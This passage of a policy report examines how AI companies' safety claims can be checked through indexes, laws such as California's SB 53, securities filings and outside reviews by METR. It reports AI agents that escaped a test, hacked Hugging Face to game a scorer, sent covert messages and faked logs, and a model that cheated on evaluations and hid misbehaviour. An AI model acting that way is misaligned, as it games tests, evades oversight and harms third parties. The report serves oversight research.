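| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | F |

In the Transparency Index, the middle group averaged 36 out of 100 and the bottom group 15. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* gives Meta's index score, which had been 60 a year earlier.

All three scorings place Meta below OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and xAI and Mistral do badly on both indexes. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments but scored below Amazon, Anthropic and Google on transparency. The two projects assessed different things. A third of the Transparency Index concerns what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Companies are especially secretive about data and computing power, and the White House commitments did not require them to disclose either.

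DeepSeek was in the same transparency group as OpenAI, partly because it releases its model weights, but it failed on safety, and the Future of Life Institute found that it had no published safety framework. A procurement officer who looked only at the transparency score could reach the opposite conclusion from a colleague who looked only at the safety score.

The agreement between the first two columns is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both projects, and Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Transparency Index. All three scorings also depend heavily on companies' own documents, so a false statement that a company repeated consistently could earn it credit in each.

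### What makes a promise checkable

Wang and colleagues found some of the White House commitments almost impossible to score. The companies had agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but the commitment did not define "empowering". Wang and colleagues chose to require a named team with enough resources or authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection met that standard. Other researchers could reasonably have chosen a different one.

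They recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit each company's role, since a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a company that does not develop models. Finally, they recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done, for example six months after signing.

Following that advice, a company could replace the promise about its safety team with something like this: "From 1 March 2027, our head of trust and safety must sign a release form before we offer any new model to the public, and we will publish each form within 30 days." This version has four features that the original lacked:

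- a named actor, the head of trust and safety
- a specific act, signing the form before release
- a date from which the promise applies
- agreed evidence, the published form.

An outsider could list the company's releases, look for a form for each one and compare the dates. A missing form would be a breach, though under the original wording it would not have been evidence of one. The company would still decide what counted as a "new model", as Google did with Deep Think, and an outsider could not tell from the form whether the person who signed it had felt free to refuse.

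Agreed evidence is also of little use if nobody can examine it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that privacy and consumer protection agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading accounts of a company's training data, so the work may fall to people who sue the developer. The technical methods for checking such accounts from outside are not ready either.

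### Security and trade secrets

Companies can object that public scores punish them for being careful. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don’t Trust the Process* that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security to justify limits on outside access. Wang and colleagues accept part of this. A company that described its defences against theft in full could help a thief, and it may lack the authority to publish information it has shared with governments or other companies.

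They reply that most companies could still publish more than they do. At least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, apparently without thinking that this endangered it. That is a fair answer to companies that publish nothing. But Anthropic earned its point for detecting insider threats because its policy indicated that a programme existed. That statement has too little detail to help an attacker much or to show readers much about whether the programme works. To show that it works, Anthropic would have to reveal what it monitors and what it has caught, which an attacker would want to know. The Future of Life Institute did not try to assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it.

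Secrecy does not explain other gaps well. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws in AI systems. Companies have a reason to publicize these schemes, because publicity attracts more reports, so the most likely explanation for most of the eight is that they had no scheme. Cohere may be an exception, since it had an invitation-only scheme and the researchers could not tell what it covered.

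Some companies that declined to take part in the Transparency Index gave reasons other than secrecy. One told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy. Another considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell to businesses.

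## Reports that the law requires

Some governments now require AI companies to report certain information, and can penalise those that file a false report or none at all. By contrast, a company breaks no law by giving a vague answer in its Hiroshima report or ignoring an index's survey. Legal requirements should improve the evidence, because they make lying riskier and do not let companies opt out, as Meta and xAI have from the Hiroshima framework. How much the evidence improves depends on what companies must report, whether anyone checks the reports, and who can read them.

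### Who must report what

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires serious incidents to be reported under two articles. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a report triggers an investigation of that incident, but reports go to different authorities and nobody is responsible for combining or publishing them. They add that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

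| Law | Who reports incidents | Who receives the reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | National authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
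| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | State authorities | No duty to publish |

A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses one in its work. The two American laws are narrower than the EU's, covering only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. In May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents specifically. By October Illinois had enacted a law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

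The AI Act also provides for an EU database in which providers register their high-risk systems before putting them on the market. Most of it is meant to be public, but the 2024 text puts entries on policing, migration and border control in a section that only authorities can read. A missing entry would mean more here than in the OECD's policy database, because a company selling a high-risk system without one may be breaking the law. But the entries are still self-reported by providers.

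### What California asks for

SB 53 is the easiest of these laws to assess because it took effect in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and a serious incident has already tested it. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places extra duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

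| What the developer must produce | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks (large developers only) | Permanently online, with a yearly review | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| A transparency report on each new or substantially changed model | By the time of release | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models (large developers only) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | State staff who need to know |
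| A report of any critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials |

In their transparency reports, large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that redacts something must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare the published and full versions, which is impossible with a Hiroshima report if the company never wrote a fuller version.

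The summaries on internal use address a gap left by promises to test models only "before release". In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had crossed a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026). The public knew because OpenAI chose to announce it. Under SB 53, the state would receive a summary of any such assessment in confidence, possibly months later.

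The law also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework or to make a materially false or misleading statement about following it. A court can therefore decide the third of the four questions, whether a company follows its measures. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex made an allegation of this kind, which depended on what OpenAI's own wording meant. Companies still write the frameworks and can weaken them, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

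The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to face the penalty, though fines for several violations would add up. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them. A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

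### The attack that California did not count

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped onto the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

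- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

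Nothing in the accounts of the attack suggests deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, so the deception clause comes closest to applying. Investigators from METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The agents did this during an evaluation, but it tested hacking skill and was not obviously "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI, so the clause arguably applied. Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

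As the state interprets the law, a developer can lose control of hundreds of agents that then attack another company and not have to tell the state. A low number in California's first yearly summary would therefore be poor evidence that little went wrong. It also wouldn't show that companies had reported everything they should. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

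The public still learned of the breach, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July and OpenAI acknowledged its part in five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). But companies do not always disclose incidents. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident either, according to Mission Local.

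State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has also called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later his office announced next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

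### Who can demand evidence

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send. A report needs to include only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The law does not let the office inspect a company, demand its logs or test its models.

Investigators would need far more than that. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. If an agent emails a customer's data to a stranger, for example, the cause may be hidden instructions on a web page, careless training, or software that failed to filter what the agent read. The agent's written reasoning might show which, but companies rarely publish it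 because it can contain sensitive information. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep such records and give them to investigators on request. SB 53 does not require this for incidents.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering government bodies to verify what they claim. The statute provides much less for verification than for trust, because government bodies can compare one company document with another but need some other legal power to see anything the company has not chosen to write down. The report acknowledges that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

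California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has such a power. He opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed the company for details of its models' security and risks, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards at OpenAI had led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers should be able to obtain internal records and question staff under oath.

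This is full verification, since OpenAI does not decide what the state asks for, but it began only after the attack became public. Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success according to Mission Local. Unlike a subpoena, a request does not legally compel a company to hand over records. Duball mentions reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up a probe into OpenAI and other developers.

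The European Commission's legal powers go further. Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, without waiting for an incident. In early December 2026 it was still preparing its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had not yet used these powers against them.

Employees are another source of evidence that a company does not control. SB 53 protects frontier developers' staff who work on the risk of critical incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General or federal authorities that it has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. In principle, an engineer in such a role can therefore safely report that the company skipped a test. An accountant or salesperson who saw the same thing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower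 law.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies with shares on American stock markets must also describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a duty much older than any AI law. They may be liable if they mislead investors. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. The filings are public and regular, so researchers can compare them with what later went wrong.

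Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Whose Risks Count?*. They screened AIM entries for actual harm, combined them with entries from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 AI incidents. They then collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. Language models sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as toxic content, privacy and fraud. The labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

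Allmendinger and colleagues then excluded most of the incidents. In 6,771 of them, no company that files with the SEC had supplied or deployed the AI system. Another 329 lacked a suitable filing from before or after the incident. For the remaining 1,901, they checked whether the company had named that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

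| Outcome | Named before the incident? | Named or reported afterwards? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, a graduate student asked Google's chatbot Gemini for help with homework, and it told the student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its January 2024 annual report that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", along with inaccuracies, discrimination and several other problems. It repeated the warning in February 2025, adding only a phrase about rights of publicity. The incident therefore counts as covered, although an investor reading either report would not have learned that it happened.

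In the other incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Allmendinger and colleagues classified this as harm to the information ecosystem. Alphabet named no such risk before or after, so the incident counts as missed.

Across the whole sample, filings also named the risk type for a far larger share of system failures (67%) than of harms to society (2%). System failures are incidents in which an AI system made errors, broke down or came under attack. Harms to society include damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. Companies themselves reported 33 (1.7%) of the 1,901 incidents.

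Incidents rarely changed what companies wrote in their filings. When a company had not named a risk before an incident, it added the risk afterwards in only 9% of cases. When it had, it usually left the passage as it was or made unrelated changes. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts. In its next filing, Meta wrote more about the risks of AI agents but did not acknowledge that one had materialised. Meta made that filing only 13 days after the attack began, so it may not yet have known.

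### Why liability did not close the gap

Companies could leave out half of these risk types without necessarily breaking the law, because the law protects investors. In 2018 an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The accident was serious for the workers, but its cost was probably trivial for a company of Amazon's size. Amazon named no AI harm in its annual reports before or after. Tesla, by contrast, had named the risk in advance for 93% of its incidents. Crashes involving driver assistance could seriously damage a carmaker's business.

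One theory is that harms to other people eventually become harms to investors, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. The results support this only in part. Filings covered fewer than half of discrimination and privacy incidents, but they covered a far smaller share of harms to society. People can sue over a privacy violation, but no particular person has a claim when the quality of public information declines. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what incidents cost them, so some of the incidents missing from filings may have been expensive ones whose risk the company failed to disclose.

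Fraud fits the theory less well than expected. Scams damage a platform's reputation, yet 42% of incidents in that category were missed. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this is because victims bear most of the loss and platforms have legal protection for what other people post.

Companies are also unlikely to be held liable for a warning about what might happen. Alphabet's sentence about harmful content, for example, could hardly turn out to be false. A lawyer who wants to protect the company will list more risks, whether or not the company is especially exposed to them. This happened with cybersecurity, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Before the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies' warnings were associated with later breaches. The link weakened afterward because companies disclosed the risk regardless of their exposure.

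The same thing may be happening with AI. The share of incidents that filings missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though they have still missed 96% of harms to society since 2024. Companies seem to have been responding to general concern about AI more than to their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 occasions on which a company started to name a type of AI risk, and only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Nearly all of the 972 came after the release of ChatGPT, when companies added many kinds of risk at about the same time.

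Companies face a greater risk of liability when they describe something as a possibility after it has already happened. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors in this way about the misuse of user data. Companies can therefore be liable for misleading filings, but this liability does not require them to tell the public about every harm.

### How far the study can be trusted

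The headline figures depend on how closely a filing has to match an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with looser rules.

| What counts as naming the risk | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Harms to society missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same risk type, out of 24 | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Any risk in the same domain, out of seven | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 26% | 20% | 33% |

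The gap between system failures and harms to society appears in every version, but its size varies. Under the seven domains, a company that warns of inaccurate chatbot answers is also counted as warning of harm to the information ecosystem. Allmendinger and colleagues reasonably consider that too generous. Still, the 98% figure depends on the categories as well as on the companies.

In a sample of 94 incidents counted as covered, the filing described the right kind of harm in 89, but almost half of those descriptions were only general. A stricter comparison would have found more missed incidents.

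The study also has the same gaps as the news-based databases it draws on, and it overrepresents large companies in English-speaking countries. Five companies account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. Language models did most of the labelling and may have misread some incidents or filings.

The absence of private companies matters most for frontier AI. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic files with the SEC. The study therefore cannot show how the two would describe their risks to investors if they had to.

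Allmendinger and colleagues propose that companies should also have to disclose serious harm to other people, even when it costs investors nothing. Alternatively, regulators could make such harm expensive for companies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but these fines are for banned uses of AI and would not cover most of the incidents in the study.

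### Who gets to see the reports

Incident reports under the AI laws should rest on better evidence than news stories or securities filings. The company knows what its system did, it must report within days, and in California a large developer can face a penalty for hiding the incident or for lying about how it manages catastrophic risks. But those reports are confidential. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law because, in the legislature's view, disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That concern is fair, since a detailed account of how agents escaped a test environment might help someone else arrange an escape. Companies may also write more frankly if competitors and journalists cannot read the reports.

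People outside the authority that receives an incident report may not get to see it. California's officials may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and relevant state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments or international organisations. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, even if that rule does not require companies to report to California, so the state might stop receiving some reports. In the EU, an incident involving a hiring system would go to a national authority and one involving a frontier model to the AI Office.

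The OECD can read Alphabet's broad warnings to investors, but not a developer's account of a specific failure. From 2027 it will also be able to read California's yearly summary, if the state publishes it. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so OECD staff won't be able to tell reliably whether an incident in it is already in AIM.

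## Outside testing and review of AI companies so far

AI companies have invited a few outside organisations to see material that appears in no registry, index or public filing. Some tested a model, which shows how it behaved under particular conditions. Others reviewed part of a company's safety work, which can show whether the company follows its own rules. Tests are much more common than reviews. A good test result for one model does not show that the company handles its other models properly.

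### What outsiders usually get to see

In a survey of outside assessment as of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of the most capable models. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

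Most assessors could only send prompts to a model and read its answers. They rarely had more than a few weeks for an assessment, and often just days. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had deeper access when they tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, as did METR and Apollo in pilot projects. But the deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of consisted of:

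- some internal documents
- the model's written reasoning
- versions of the model that refuse fewer requests
- one staff interview
- private assurances from the company.

Companies sometimes updated a model during testing, or substituted a weaker one when demand was high, without telling assessors, so assessors could not always be sure which model they were testing. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, so readers cannot ask them what they did.

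Most assessors measured what models could do and did not check specific company claims. Brundage and colleagues say this was partly because the companies' claims were often too vague to check. They knew of no outside assessment of a company's safety culture. They relied on their own experience where they had no published source.

Government assessors need an invitation too, which is why Anthropic could decline British testing of a new model in September 2026.

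### A test of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One question was whether Sol had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, Sol's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire.

METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The model Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these cheating attempts.

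| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and had not reached the Critical level. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the company under assessment.

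METR also saw Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about similar incidents. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because this suggested OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. But METR warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them, and that ruling this out would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

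Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The main model involved was an internal one that METR's June evaluation had not covered.

### A review of Anthropic's risk report

METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR saw the report with and without redactions, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. An observatory that receives only the published version cannot make that assessment.

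In 2026, METR did a similar review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Opus 4.6 scored so highly on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met its threshold.

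Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and details of how it had followed up with staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems:

- The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so the same answer covered a 1% chance and a 49% chance.
- Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted people whose answers implied higher risk, which may have put pressure on them to change their minds.
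- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether a stricter safety level applied.

METR checked a company claim in a small but clear way when it found the miscounted answer. It compared a published sentence with the evidence behind it and found the sentence was wrong, which nobody could have done from the risk report alone. But METR learned about the missing answer from Anthropic and saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it still depended on Anthropic's candour.

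METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. It based its conclusion on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research during months of public use. A registry that recorded only METR's agreement would omit its judgment of the report's evidence, which is the more useful part of the finding.

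The review ran from 6 March to 27 April, and METR (2026) published it on 8 May. By then Opus 4.6 had been on the market for months, so the review could not have influenced its release. The review did make it likely that Anthropic would correct the risk report. METR published a second version of the review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

### A pilot with four companies

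Reviews of this kind cover one company's argument about particular models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), however, covers the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, including unreleased ones. Each company shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

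METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it very robust against a company's efforts to stop it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company.

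This risk assessment comes closer to reviewing a company than testing one model does, because the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors its agents. But METR did not set out to check whether each company was following its published policies. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so readers cannot tell from the report which had the best safeguards.

### The Hugging Face investigation

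After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders study what its agents had done. Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to disclose so much. According to METR, two of its researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff.

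The transcripts helped show why the agents had joined the attack, which was most often to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. According to Greenblatt, it excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, all of which an audit of OpenAI would have to cover. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents in training had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July.

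OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

Readers on the forum LessWrong discussed these limits under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. Quoting the full report, they noted that the original plan was for two days on site, and that OpenAI invited the team back twice when the data proved inadequate. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind most of the activity, so the team could not run it. Short of time, the team also relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, the model's write-up did not make clear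 that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively.

One reader thought these terms were too restrictive for the report to be called independent. Another replied, in effect, that it was much better than having only the company's version. Both have a point, because the report is good evidence of what the agents did that week but weak evidence of how well OpenAI was managing its risks.

METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data.

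### Who controlled publication, and who paid

| Assessment | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Review and approve METR's post, and legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report | Redact sensitive information or veto publication altogether |
| Four-company pilot | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw without anyone announcing it, but not veto the final report |
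| Hugging Face investigation | Agree the scope with the investigators in advance |

METR reports that it did not change its conclusions about Sol after OpenAI's review, and that Anthropic redacted nothing. METR still warned readers not to treat the Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight. An assessor who knows a company can block a report may write more cautiously, even if the company never blocks one.

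Anthropic weakened its veto by letting METR say publicly that the review was under way, since people would have noticed if it had never appeared. But companies could leave the four-company pilot silently at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information, so outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew.

METR acknowledges how much it needs good relations with companies. In the pilot, it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An assessor with a legal right of access would have less reason to do either.

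Money is a smaller problem in METR's case. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, as is its standard policy, and donors support it. OpenAI did cover the cost of running the AI models that analysed the transcripts, which METR put at about $400,000 at market prices, according to a reader who quoted the report. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors in general relied on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. But even an assessor that takes no money from a company needs that company's permission to see its next model.

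### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also need help from employees, who know which records exist and what they mean. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely staff can help them.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give more specific reasons.

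The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way Korbak communicated with METR as the reason but gave no further details, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

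Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR could still tell it something that company policy protects, and a company could enforce such a policy selectively against people it found inconvenient. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policies and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors, who may then never learn that a relevant document exists. The researchers feared that communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety, though nobody has measured this. California's whistleblower protections might not help employees who talk to METR, because it is not one of the authorities they cover.

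The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company.

### The White House accord

OpenAI had made a broader promise about outside scrutiny ten days before it announced the dismissals. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The White House's December statement lists SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

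Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how well they act as their developers intend, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
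3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

On paper, this goes well beyond testing a model. To check whether a company's controls were working, an auditor would have to examine the company itself, which few outsiders have done. The accord also lets the auditor report problems to someone other than the managers responsible for them.

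The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow.

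The accord had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to monitor the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
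| Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Outsiders will be able to check some of this easily. They can see whether a company has announced a plan, and a named auditor can confirm that the company has hired it. The quality of the auditor's work is another matter, because the accord and its deadlines leave most of the terms open:

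- **Access:** they do not entitle auditors to see any particular models, records or staff.
- **Criteria:** they do not specify what counts as a control that works. Companies must hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due.
- **Publication:** auditors report to the board committee, with no stated duty to publish anything.
- **Timing:** there is no date by which an auditor must finish.

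The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether controls are working. The White House's December statement describes someone hired to "monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company might meet the White House's description by paying for tests of its models, without letting anyone examine its controls. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" could also be read to allow this.

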